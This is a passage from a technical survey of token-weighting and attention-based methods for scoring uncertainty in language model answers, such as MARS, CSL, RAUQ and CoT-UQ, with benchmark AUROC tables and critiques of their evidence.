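| All tokens equally (standard MARS) | 0.751 | 0.780 |
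| Only the most uncertain token | 0.751 | 0.777 |
| Only the least uncertain token | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| No relevance weights | 0.702 | 0.726 |

These are AUROCs for single answers on TriviaQA. Finding the right phrase doesn't help if the weight falls on a token that the model could hardly get wrong. Putting the weight on the most uncertain token made almost no difference for single answers, but it improved predictive entropy from 0.759 to 0.771 with Llama and from 0.785 to 0.792 with Mistral. Equal sharing, which Bakman and colleagues kept as their standard, may therefore not be the best option when several sampled answers are available.

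The paper's pseudocode differs from its main text on the order of these steps. It divides a phrase's raw relevance by the number of tokens before the softmax, and at such a low temperature the order matters a lot. Suppose a four-token name has a raw relevance of 0.9 and a one-token word has 0.3. If the softmax comes first, the name gets nearly all the weight. If the division comes first, each token of the name enters the softmax with 0.225, and the one-token word gets about 1,800 times the weight of each name token. Anyone reimplementing MARS should check which order they are using, especially for long names.

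### One small model for both steps

Running Flair once and BEM once per phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the outputs of both. They started from BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, and replaced its last layer with two small output layers. One marks whether each token starts or continues a phrase, and the other predicts the token's relevance.

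The training set had 69,192 questions from TriviaQA and 87,925 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Four language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered them. Flair marked the phrase boundaries, and BEM provided the relevance values. Labelling took about 200 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors, and training took seven hours. Bakman and colleagues used no human relevance labels, but suggest that such labels could improve the weights.

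Once trained, the small model reads the question and answer once, however long the answer is. This adds an estimated 1.5% to the computation and memory that a 7-billion-parameter language model needs. TokenSAR runs a model three times as large once for every token, so for a ten-token answer MARS needs about a thirtieth of the computation. The small model's errors were no larger on new data than on its training data, which suggests that it did not simply memorise the examples. However, the published losses do not show how often it picks the same phrase as BEM.

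### Results on short factual questions

The main experiments covered five open models: Llama-2-7B, its chat version, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. They answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQA from memory, without a supporting text. GPT-3.5 compared each answer with the reference and judged whether it was correct. Bakman and colleagues then calculated three kinds of uncertainty, first with length-normalised scores and then with MARS in their place. Predictive entropy and semantic entropy used five sampled answers per question. Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

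| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.647 |
| Single answer with MARS | 0.748 | 0.696 | 0.660 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.701 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Predictive entropy with MARS | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Semantic entropy with MARS | 0.804 | 0.726 | 0.697 |

MARS improved all 45 combinations of model, question set and score. The average gain for a single answer was 0.028. The largest gains were 0.062 for predictive entropy and 0.015 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probably gains less because grouping answers by meaning already removes some of the noise from wording. Each figure comes from a single run, and some gains are tiny (0.002 in one case). Still, such consistent improvement is hard to attribute to chance, even though the combinations share questions and answers.

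Bakman and colleagues write that MARS makes the two scores that need less computation competitive with ordinary semantic entropy. This is generous, since semantic entropy without MARS outperformed both in all 15 combinations of model and question set. MARS raised the average result for the single-answer score from 0.673 to 0.702, closing a little under half of the gap to semantic entropy's 0.735. Single-answer scoring with MARS may still be the better choice when there is no time to generate five more answers and use an entailment model to compare them.

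The gains were largest on TriviaQA and smallest on WebQA, the only one of the three datasets that did not supply training questions for the weighting model. The test questions came from separate parts of the data, and the weighting model wasn't trained on whether answers were correct, so the overlap in datasets isn't a leak in the usual sense. But the weights may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question. Changing the language model seems to matter less. Llama-2-13B supplied no training answers, yet its single-answer score on TriviaQA improved by 0.058, more than any other model's.

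The prompt may also have helped. It contained two worked examples, both answered in full sentences. One answer was that the capital city of Australia is Canberra. Models that copy this style produce many words that MARS discounts. If the prompt asked for only the answer, many replies would be single phrases, for which MARS and the length-normalised score are identical.

The choice of baselines is a more serious gap. The results tables omit both TokenSAR and the plain sum of surprisals, which did almost as well as TokenSAR on Duan and colleagues' chat models. Some of the gain from MARS could therefore come from undoing the dilution that length normalisation causes. The experiments also never replace BEM with a sentence-similarity model while keeping everything else the same. They show that weights from MARS beat equal weights and that phrases beat tokens, but not how much of the improvement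 comes from taking the question into account.

### Longer answers and specialised subjects

Bakman and colleagues worked with two physicians to select 415 questions from MedMCQA that have an objective answer without the multiple-choice options. A version of Llama-2-7B-chat adapted to medicine answered them, and GPT-4 graded the answers. MARS raised the AUROC of a single answer from 0.624 to 0.629, of predictive entropy from 0.596 to 0.603, and of semantic entropy from 0.629 to 0.645. With only 415 questions, a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

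They attribute this to medical answers often needing several sentences of explanation. This fits the formula, since an answer with several claims can be wrong in any of them, while the softmax tends to pick out a single phrase. If that phrase is the name of a disease and the error is in the dose, half of the score depends on the wrong phrase. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *TruthTorchLM* includes MARS, also observe that most methods for predicting whether an answer is true were designed for short answers. For longer text, the library first splits the answer into separate claims.

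The original tests covered only English questions with an objective answer. For an open-ended request, such as career advice, there may be no single phrase that answers it, and BEM's training gives little guidance on what counts as relevant. Its training data also came from general encyclopedia articles, so its relevance scores may be inaccurate in technical fields.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ChemAU*, make a similar objection for chemistry. Their system looks for doubtful steps in a language model's reasoning and sends them to a specialist model for correction. They decided against meaning-based weights after a general sentence-similarity model rated sentences with completely different chemical terms as almost identical. This is weaker evidence against MARS than against TokenSAR, because the test did not involve BEM and it replaced one term with another. MARS removes the term, which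 leaves a gap that may be easier to detect.

Liu and colleagues also describe a more serious problem for any weighted score. In one example, the language model confused two iron compounds and used the wrong name in three successive steps. Its probability for that name rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and then to 1.0 because the earlier mentions were in its context. A method that puts most of its weight on the last mention would therefore assign low uncertainty to the mistake. Liu and colleagues instead use the highest token surprisal in each step, adjusted for the step's position in the chain.

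*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the unchanged MARS formula as one of several measures of what a model knows. It tested OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, on multiple-choice questions. Without examples in the prompt, MARS had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.65 on facts from the training data and 0.48 to 0.53 on later events, which is close to guessing. The questions about later events were unusually hard, because Ye and colleagues kept only those that all three sizes of the model had failed in every open-ended attempt. A correct choice was therefore probably a lucky guess, which no score based on token probabilities could be expected to recognise. With five examples in the prompt, the AUROC range for later events rose to 0.53 to 0.60.

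## Relevance read from the model's own attention

TokenSAR and MARS both use a second model to estimate which words matter, but a transformer's attention mechanism already computes something that looks like relevance. It gives earlier tokens shares of influence, called attention weights, that add up to 1. An attention head computes one set of these weights, and every layer has many heads running in parallel. One head might draw mainly on the previous word and another on the subject of the sentence. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads in total, and Llama-2-13B has 1,600.

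Contextualized Sequence Likelihood (CSL), the method that Lin and colleagues proposed as an alternative to TokenSAR, turns these attention weights into relevance weights.

### Asking for a verdict and ignoring it

After the model has answered a question, CSL shows it the question and its answer in a new prompt. The prompt tells the model to focus on the answer and reply Y if it is correct or N if it isn't. Four worked examples come first, including one that accepts a correct answer with bad grammar. The prompt ends with "Decision:". CSL then measures only how much attention the prompt's last token gives to each token of the answer, without using the verdict. The theory is that a model about to judge an answer will attend to the words that make it right or wrong.

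If $a_i$ is the attention on the $i$-th answer token, its relevance weight is

$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The score is then the usual weighted sum of surprisals, using the probabilities the model assigned when it first wrote the answer. Suppose a head gives 0.07 of its attention to "Venus" in "The answer is Venus", 0.01 to each of the other three words, and 0.90 to the rest of the prompt. The four words receive 0.10 in total, so the weights are 0.7 for "Venus" and 0.1 for each other word, as in the earlier example.

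Ignoring the verdict probably loses little, because these models' verdicts were poor. Lin and colleagues also tested P(True), an older method that asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "true" as a confidence score. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

To check that the prompt directs attention to the relevant words, they paired a "when", a "who" and a "what" question with the same answer, that Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. For each of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads, they compared the attention on the date under the "when" question with its average under the other two. They did the same for the people under the "who" question and the event under the "what" question. Attention to the relevant words was higher in all three cases ($p < 10^{-88}$).

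That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts the heads as separate observations when they all belong to one model reading one sentence. The test shows that the shift was widespread among the heads for this answer, but other answers might behave differently. The result is still encouraging, because the answer stayed the same while the question changed. A method that compares the answer only with a shortened version of itself would give the same weights under all three questions.

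### Choosing ten heads out of a thousand

Many attention heads do things that have little to do with whether an answer is correct, such as tracking grammar, so CSL uses only the most useful ones. To find them, Lin and colleagues took 1,000 questions with answers already marked right or wrong, computed a CSL score from each head alone, and measured that score's AUROC. They kept the ten heads with the highest AUROC and averaged their attention weights.

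This makes CSL a lightly supervised method. It trains no new model, but it needs 1,000 labelled answers, while the length-normalised score and TokenSAR need none. The experiments don't compare CSL with other ways to use those labels, such as choosing between simpler scores or fitting a small classifier.

Using the single best head beat equal weights, and performance peaked at around ten heads. Averaging all the heads, which requires no labels, still gave a small improvement over equal weights.

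A variant called CSL-Next skips the extra prompt and uses the attention when the model has finished its answer and is about to produce the next token. It selects heads in the same way, but here selection is essential, because averaging all the heads did significantly worse than weighting all tokens equally. CSL-Next adds almost no computation. CSL has to process one more prompt, which still takes much less computation than generating more answers.

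### Results on three question sets

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits into validation and test questions. The average AUROCs were:

| Questions and model | Summed surprisal | Length-normalised | CSL-Next | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.767 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
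| Natural Questions, Gemma | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.897 |
| CoQA, Mistral | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| CoQA, Llama | 0.695 | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.733 |
| CoQA, Gemma | 0.708 | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.733 |

CSL beat both plain scores every time. On Natural Questions with Mistral, the gain over the length-normalised score was 0.056, about ten times the variation between splits. Gains over the better plain score were much smaller on TriviaQA (0.010 to 0.020) and CoQA (0.008 to 0.013). On TriviaQA the plain scores were already close to 0.89, so there was less room to improve.

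Natural Questions was also the hardest set to grade. Lin and colleagues combined the judgments of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, which matched human graders on 98% of sampled answers for the other two sets but only 92% for this one. The result doesn't seem to depend on the graders, though, since the gain for Mistral was 0.052 with Llama-2-70B as the only judge.

Using CSL instead of the ordinary sequence probability in semantic entropy also helped. Compared with length-normalised semantic entropy, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.787 on Natural Questions and from 0.904 to 0.911 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, none of the three models gained more than 0.005.

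The comparison with sampling is less clear-cut. One baseline scores an answer by how well it agrees with five further samples. CSL beat it in all nine cases when the samples were drawn at a low temperature, which makes them less varied. At a higher temperature, the baseline beat CSL by 0.023 to 0.033 on CoQA and roughly tied with it on Natural Questions, so CSL's advantage there is mostly that it takes less computation.

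### Is the gain a fluke?

Selecting the ten best of a thousand attention heads may pick some that scored well only by luck. Lin and colleagues raise this concern and offer three kinds of evidence against it.

The ranking of heads hardly changes between the validation and test questions. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the rank correlation was above 0.97. The ranking is therefore very unlikely to be pure luck, but both sets of questions come from the same dataset, so a head could still rank highly because of some quirk in it.

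CSL and CSL-Next also tend to emphasise the same tokens, although they read attention at different points and after different prompts. For most answers, the correlation between their weights was close to 1. This agreement is only limited evidence that the weights reflect relevance, because both versions choose heads using the same labels and surprisals. If weighting a certain kind of token happens to predict errors, both will choose heads that attend to those tokens, whether or not the tokens are relevant.

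The most informative check was to choose the attention heads on CoQA, where the model reads a passage, and use them on the other two datasets, where it answers from memory. CSL still beat the length-normalised score for every model, but its average gain fell from 0.029 to 0.012. For Mistral on Natural Questions, CSL's score dropped from 0.767 to 0.727, compared with a baseline of 0.711. The standard deviation across splits was 0.033, about twice the remaining gain. CSL-Next fell below the baseline in three of the six cases.

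The improvement is real, but well over half of it depended on having labels for the same kind of question. A developer who can't label answers from the intended use can expect a gain closer to 0.01 than 0.05. The extra prompt seems worth adding here because it makes the choice of heads less fragile.

### Does attention measure relevance?

Researchers have long disputed whether attention shows importance. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with importance measured from gradients, which track how much a small change to an input changes the output. They could also construct very different attention patterns that led to the same prediction. Their models were much older and smaller, but large transformers give another reason for doubt. By the middle layers, each position already contains information from earlier tokens,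 so a head that attends to "landed" may be picking up information about Armstrong.

Some attention has little to do with meaning. For example, some models give the first token of the prompt a disproportionate share of attention. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), which traces attention from an answer back through the reasoning before it, therefore sets the attention on that token to zero. CSL avoids this problem by counting only attention to the answer and rescaling it.

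CSL can work without settling the dispute, because it only needs weights that help find errors, and head selection tests for that. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that the weights measure relevance. A head that happened to give the most weight to the most surprising token would also do well, and the baselines in the CSL experiments don't include the maximum token surprisal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen heads sometimes emphasise tokens that people would not consider important. The Moon-landing experiment is better evidence of relevance than the AUROCs, but it covers only one answer.

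Work on program repair shows why the missing baseline matters. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* uses attention in the opposite direction, measuring how much later tokens attend to each token. It scores each token by multiplying $1-p_i$, the probability the model gave to all other tokens, by one plus that attention, then averages the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. A simpler method ignores attention and averages the lowest token probabilities. On bug fixes judged by exact match, the two methods' Brier scores (the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome) differed by at most 0.01 for each of 14 models. The single lowest token probability did at least as well as either method for every model. In code, where one wrong token can break a program, finding the least certain token seems to matter more than knowing how much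 the rest depends on it.

### Attention as a sign of error

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* introduced Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ), which uses attention for a different purpose. The paper starts from an error by Llama-3.1-8B, which wrongly mentioned a falcon when asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. One attention head normally gave a lot of attention to the preceding token, but that attention dropped sharply at "falcon". The same pattern appeared in other models and on other tasks.

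RAUQ picks one head per layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the answer. This needs no labels. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token, starting with $c_1=p_1$ and continuing with

$$c_i=\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1},$$

where $a_{i,i-1}$ is the chosen head's attention from token $i$ to the one before it. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.2 for base models. The uncertainty for a layer is the average of $-\ln c_i$, and the final score is the highest value among the middle third of the layers. For models trained to follow instructions, RAUQ replaces $p_i$ with a measure based on entropy and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9.

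Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token's confidence is 0.8. If the attention between them is 0.6, the token's confidence is 0.56, which adds 0.57 to the sum before averaging. If the attention drops to 0.1, the confidence is 0.24 and the token adds 1.41. The token's own surprisal is 0.11 in both cases.

RAUQ uses attention as extra evidence about whether a token is wrong, and to determine how much uncertainty carries over from the previous token. Attention isn't a relevance weight here, because all tokens count equally in the final average. Using it this way lets RAUQ give high uncertainty to an answer whose tokens all have high probability, which no weighted average of surprisals can do. It doesn't catch every confident error. Most of the wrong answers it rated as safe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, were common misconceptions.

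On twelve datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.413. Removing attention from the formula lowered this to 0.330, and removing the carried-over confidence lowered it to 0.388. Choosing the heads with 100 labelled examples per task made no real difference for RAUQ, unlike for CSL. RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, while SAR added 820%.

RAUQ's lead over the length-normalised score is modest, however. Averaged over four base models and three kinds of task, the AUROC was 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as the length-normalised score does. RAUQ scored higher than perplexity on translation for all four models, the same or higher on question answering, and lower on summarisation for two models.

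### Re-tests of RAUQ

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested RAUQ on six instruction-tuned models. RAUQ beat perplexity on all six, with AUROC gains ranging from less than 0.001 to 0.092. But averaging attention over all heads did slightly better than picking one head per layer for five of the six models. This fits poorly with the original explanation that averaging hides the signal.

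These results may overstate how well the method works in practice, for two reasons. Hajji and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on benchmarks that were also part of the final test, and they pooled all the datasets before computing the AUROC. A score can do well on pooled data by separating questions about things that don't exist from easy questions about a passage, without separating right from wrong answers within either group. They report a similar pattern for Mistral, where the signal for unanswerable questions was clear across datasets but weaker within one dataset.

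Attention helped most when the supplied text contradicted itself. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of such passages, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.504 and semantic entropy 0.469, both about as good as guessing, while RAUQ had 0.709. A model can give the same unsupported answer confidently every time, so neither its token probabilities nor its other samples show a problem. Replacing RAUQ's attention to the previous token with average attention to the input raised its AUROC to 0.722. When the model lacked a fact, semantic entropy did best.

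Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, obtained weaker results on four models and four datasets. The probability-based version of RAUQ had a lower PRR than plain sequence probability in 12 of 16 cases. It had a higher PRR in three, all on SQuAD, where answers had a median of 18 tokens, compared with three or four on the other datasets. Some of that advantage may come from dividing by length. The entropy-based version did better, beating average token entropy, which also divides by length, in 11 of 16 cases, including all four on SQuAD. Attention therefore seems to add something, but for very short answers, sequence probability might work as well, and it needs no extra computation.

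Kim and colleagues also propose a method that disrupts attention instead of reading it. It switches off a random 15% of the heads in one layer, recomputes the probabilities of the finished answer, and repeats this 40 times. If the predictions for a token change a lot, the token depended on a few particular heads, and the method scores it as uncertain even if the model was originally confident. The single-answer version tied with or beat semantic entropy in 10 of 12 cases where the answer came from a supplied text. On TriviaQA, where no text was supplied, it never beat sequence probability.

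Other recent methods predict errors from how attention is distributed, without using token probabilities. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) measures how widely each head spreads its attention, and either averages the results or feeds them to a classifier. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on how strongly each head concentrates on sinks, which are tokens that attract heavy attention whatever their meaning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) trains a classifier on how far each head's attention is from uniform, and finds that the signal is strongest in the middle layers and on names and numbers. Names and numbers are often the tokens that a relevance weight should favour, but this classifier does not take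 their surprisal as input.

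## Scoring only selected tokens in short answers, function calls and reasoning

Hard selection is the limiting case of relevance weighting, in which each token gets full weight or none. It needs a rule for finding the tokens that matter, but not for how much each one matters. Filler can't dilute the score because it is excluded. But if the rule drops the word that is wrong, the score contains no information about that word. Unlike hard selection, MARS spreads half of its weight evenly over the answer, so every token contributes to the score.

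A method also has to combine the selected probabilities into one number. As with whole answers, adding the surprisals is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so every extra token lowers the confidence. Averaging the surprisals removes the effect of the number of tokens. This difference explains some results that at first seem to be about relevance.

### The first token of a short answer

When a model answers a trivia question with a bare name, its first token often settles which name it will be. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore base their confidence score on that position alone. Their program finds the first token with content, skipping white space, punctuation and set prefixes such as "Answer:". It takes the 100 most probable candidates for that position and rescales their probabilities, $q_1,\dots,q_{100}$, to sum to 1. First-token confidence is one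 minus the normalised entropy of these candidates:

$$\phi = 1-\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{100} q_i\ln q_i}{\ln 100}.$$

The result is 1 if a single candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two names gives 0.85, because the score only falls to 0 when the split is even across all 100 candidates. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the answer has an 85% chance of being right.

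The formula uses entropy where most weighted scores use surprisal, so it also depends on the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. That was a disadvantage in Malinin and Gales's translation experiment because many of the alternatives were acceptable translations. At the start of a short factual answer, the alternatives are more likely to be rival answers.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered from memory, and a larger model judged the answers. The main competitor was semantic agreement, which draws ten more answers, groups them by meaning with an entailment model, and measures the share that agree with the original answer. These are the AUROCs:

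| Questions and model | First token | Semantic agreement | Significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | no |
| PopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | yes |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | yes |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | no |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | no |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | yes |
| **Mean** | **0.820** | **0.793** | |

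Without Mistral on PopQA, the first-token score's average lead over semantic agreement shrinks from 0.027 to 0.018. Gabriel and Wang reasonably describe the result as matching semantic agreement. Even a tie would be useful, because the first-token score requires only about an eleventh as much generation. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only another 0.021 on average, which suggests that for short answers, the first token provides most of the information that ten samples do.

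Part of the advantage may come from precision. The share of the ten samples that start with the same word as the original answer measures nearly the same thing as first-token confidence, but its mean AUROC was only 0.752. Ten samples can produce only eleven different scores, whereas token probabilities can distinguish a first token with 97% probability from one with 99%.

Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that they did not test ordinary sequence probability, which also needs only one answer and requires no choice of token. Their results show that one answer can do as well as eleven, but not that its first token is a better guide than all its tokens together. Sequence probability would be a strong baseline, since Kim and colleagues found it hard to beat on answers of three or four tokens.

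The first token can also mislead. If a model's probability is divided between John Adams and John Quincy Adams, it may give "John" a high probability and show uncertainty only at the next word. Confidence also drops when the probability is divided between two correct names, such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. The rule for finding the first token skips punctuation but not ordinary words, so in "It would be Mars" it would pick "It". First-token confidence therefore depends on a prompt that gets the model to reply with only the answer. Like other scores based on token probabilities, it also misses wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

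### Choices inside a function call

A model operates other software by writing function calls, lines of code that name a function and fill in its parameters. Errors can be serious, because a call might transfer money or delete data. The tokens in a call are also easier to divide into relevant and irrelevant than those in a sentence, because the syntax determines many of them. For example, an equals sign has to follow a parameter's name.

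*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) selects the tokens at which the model must choose between continuations that probably lead to a right call and ones that probably lead to a wrong call. These tokens determine whether the model calls a function, which function it calls, which parameters it includes and what values it gives them. They also include the brackets and commas that determine whether another parameter or call follows. The remaining tokens are syntax that the format requires or the rest of a function name that the model has already begun.

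A short program selects the tokens by reading the call from left to right and classifying each token by its punctuation and the one or two tokens before it. For instance, a token after an equals sign starts a value, and a token after an opening bracket names a parameter. The program doesn't use the correct call, so it can't leak the answer into the score. One of the models writes its calls in a different format and needs a separate version of the program, which kept 54% of the tokens. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write that version from examples, the GPT-5.2 version kept 57%, and the AUROC changed by only 0.001 on average.

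In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up events in French history and the values of two sculptures by Rodin. It added `year=1882` to the last call, although the function has no such parameter. The token "year" was one of the few uncertain ones, and the program keeps it. Another was a quotation mark, which could be single or double without changing the call, and the program drops it.

Ye and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public set of requests with known correct calls. The table gives averages for four pooled tasks. Smoothed ECE is a variant of ECE that doesn't depend on bin boundaries. PRR covers rejection rates up to 50%.

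| Score | AUROC | PRR | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.147 |
| Summed surprisal, selected tokens | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.091 |
| Semantic entropy, identical calls grouped | 0.72 | 0.41 | |
| Semantic entropy, equivalent calls grouped | 0.74 | 0.45 | |

The AUROC gain of 0.02 is not reliable. When Ye and colleagues compared the two sums model by model, the median difference on the pooled tasks was zero, and none of their ten task sets showed a significant difference. The average gain must therefore come from a minority of the models. PRR improved on all ten sets, but the sets overlap, and the differences are small and were not tested for significance. Ye and colleagues conclude that selection leaves the ranking essentially unchanged.

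Leaving out the forced tokens in these function calls changes a summed score little, because most of them add almost nothing to the total surprisal. The average token in the calls had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to Natural Questions. Selection can only matter when the model is unsure about a trivial token, such as a quotation mark.

Calibration did improve on nine of the ten sets, but this may have little to do with finding the right tokens. The summed surprisal corresponds to a product of token probabilities, each below 1, and Ye and colleagues found that this product was too low. Leaving out any of these probabilities raises the product, so dropping the same number of tokens at random would also have raised it. Comparing the rule with random dropping would show how much of the improvement depends on the rule.

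Sampling was less useful for function calls than for ordinary questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups of equivalent calls, compared with 6.4 groups of answers on Natural Questions. In the Rodin example, every sample contained the same mistake, so semantic entropy would not have flagged it. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 brought semantic entropy roughly level with the selected-token score on requests that the available functions could fulfil, but generation took ten times as much compute. On the hardest task, using the selected-token score from a single answer to reject the most uncertain 30% of calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86%.

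### Keywords in a chain of reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The answer then follows almost automatically from the reasoning, so its probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* measured this on grade-school maths problems, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The average probability of the answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.494, close to the 0.5 that a model would get by being 100% confident in every answer.

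Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, look for signs of doubt in the reasoning instead. They have the model label its steps, then ask the same model to list the keywords in each step and rate their importance to the final answer from 1 to 10. The model can also mark a step as contributing nothing. Each keyword gets a probability $p_k$, which is either the mean or the minimum over its tokens. With importance ratings $t_k$, the confidence is

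$$c=\frac{\sum_k t_k\,p_k}{\sum_k t_k}.$$

The method combines hard selection with soft weights by ignoring words outside the list and weighting the listed keywords by their ratings. It averages probabilities instead of surprisals, so one very unlikely keyword can't reduce the confidence to zero.

In Zhang and Zhang's example, a model has to decide which of two films involved a country farther east. It places one in France and the other in Spain, and picks the wrong film with a probability of 1.000. The keywords in its reasoning look much less certain:

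| Keyword | Importance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In Search of the Second Amendment | 5 | 0.966 |
| France | 10 | 0.066 |
| Without the King | 5 | 1.000 |
| Spain | 10 | 0.073 |
| located further east | 7 | 0.444 |

The published weighted average is 0.387. With equal weights it would be 0.510, so most of the drop from 1.000 comes from scoring the keywords, and the rest from weighting them by their ratings. The model listed the first title twice, but the published figure counts it only once. Counting both mentions gives 0.455, so anyone reimplementing the method needs to decide how to treat repeated keywords.

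Zhang and Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts and on three sets of maths word problems. The lowest token probability in the final answer had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. TokenSAR did no better because it had so few answer tokens to weight. CoT-UQ, using the lowest token probability within each keyword instead, raised AUROC by an average of 0.117 on the multi-fact questions and 0.052 on the maths problems, but its AUROC was still only 0.59 to 0.70.

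The baselines score the final answer, while CoT-UQ scores keywords from the reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selecting keywords from the effect of scoring the reasoning. Zhang and Zhang report that weighting the keywords by importance works better than averaging them equally. But measuring what keyword selection contributes would require a comparison with an equal-weight average over all the reasoning tokens.

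The gain may be smaller in mathematics because the keywords are often single digits. Zhou and colleagues found that models are most certain about digit tokens, so the probabilities of these tokens may carry little information. Zhang and Zhang saw a related problem when they asked the model to judge its own answer and gave it parts of the reasoning as evidence. Keywords helped on the multi-fact questions, but on maths problems whole steps worked better, and keywords were sometimes worse than no evidence.

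Some errors are also missing steps, which a selection rule can't pick out because they have no tokens. In another example from the paper, a model asked to work out a year's pay added one month's salary to a bonus and gave the total as the yearly figure. The addition was correct, but the model had not multiplied the salary by twelve. The model that made the mistake also chooses the keywords, so if it has misinterpreted the question, it may rate the wrong words as important.

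### Tracing attention back from the answer

Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain (UQAC) uses the model's attention to choose the reasoning tokens, without asking the model for keywords. It starts with the tokens of the final answer and finds the earlier tokens that received the most attention from them. Nearby tokens often get high attention just because they are near, so it scales down the weights of the ten most recent ones. For each answer token, it uses the 16 attention heads with the most concentrated attention and records the highest weight that any of these heads gives to each earlier token.

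It then adds these weights over the answer tokens and selects the earlier tokens with the highest totals, up to three. The search continues backwards from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning. Unlike CSL, UQAC needs no labelled answers to choose its heads.

The result is a set $S$ containing the answer tokens and the chain of tokens that led to them. The confidence is the product of their probabilities:

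$$C=\prod_{i\in S}p_i.$$

A second version keeps at most ten tokens from the chain, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's. A third version starts from that shorter chain and swaps in plausible alternatives, one token at a time. It adds up the probability of the same answer across these variants, about seven on average, to estimate how likely the answer is regardless of the exact reasoning.

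The table shows averages for nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole response | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| UQAC, whole chain | 0.686 | 0.428 |
| UQAC, at most ten chain tokens | 0.680 | 0.216 |
| UQAC, summed over alternatives | 0.695 | 0.258 |

The product of token probabilities over the whole response is practically zero for any long text, which is why its ECE is 0.5. It still ranks the responses best, because wrong responses to these problems tend to be longer, and multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product. UQAC is better calibrated but worse at distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones.

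Shortening the chain halved the ECE and hardly affected the AUROC. The paper attributes this to long chains pushing the product towards zero, so the number of selected tokens matters, but the attention search seems to matter less. When the researchers skipped the search on three small models and chose tokens from the whole response by similarity alone, AUROC on MATH fell from 0.712 to 0.694 and ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.250.

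### Replacing the selected probabilities

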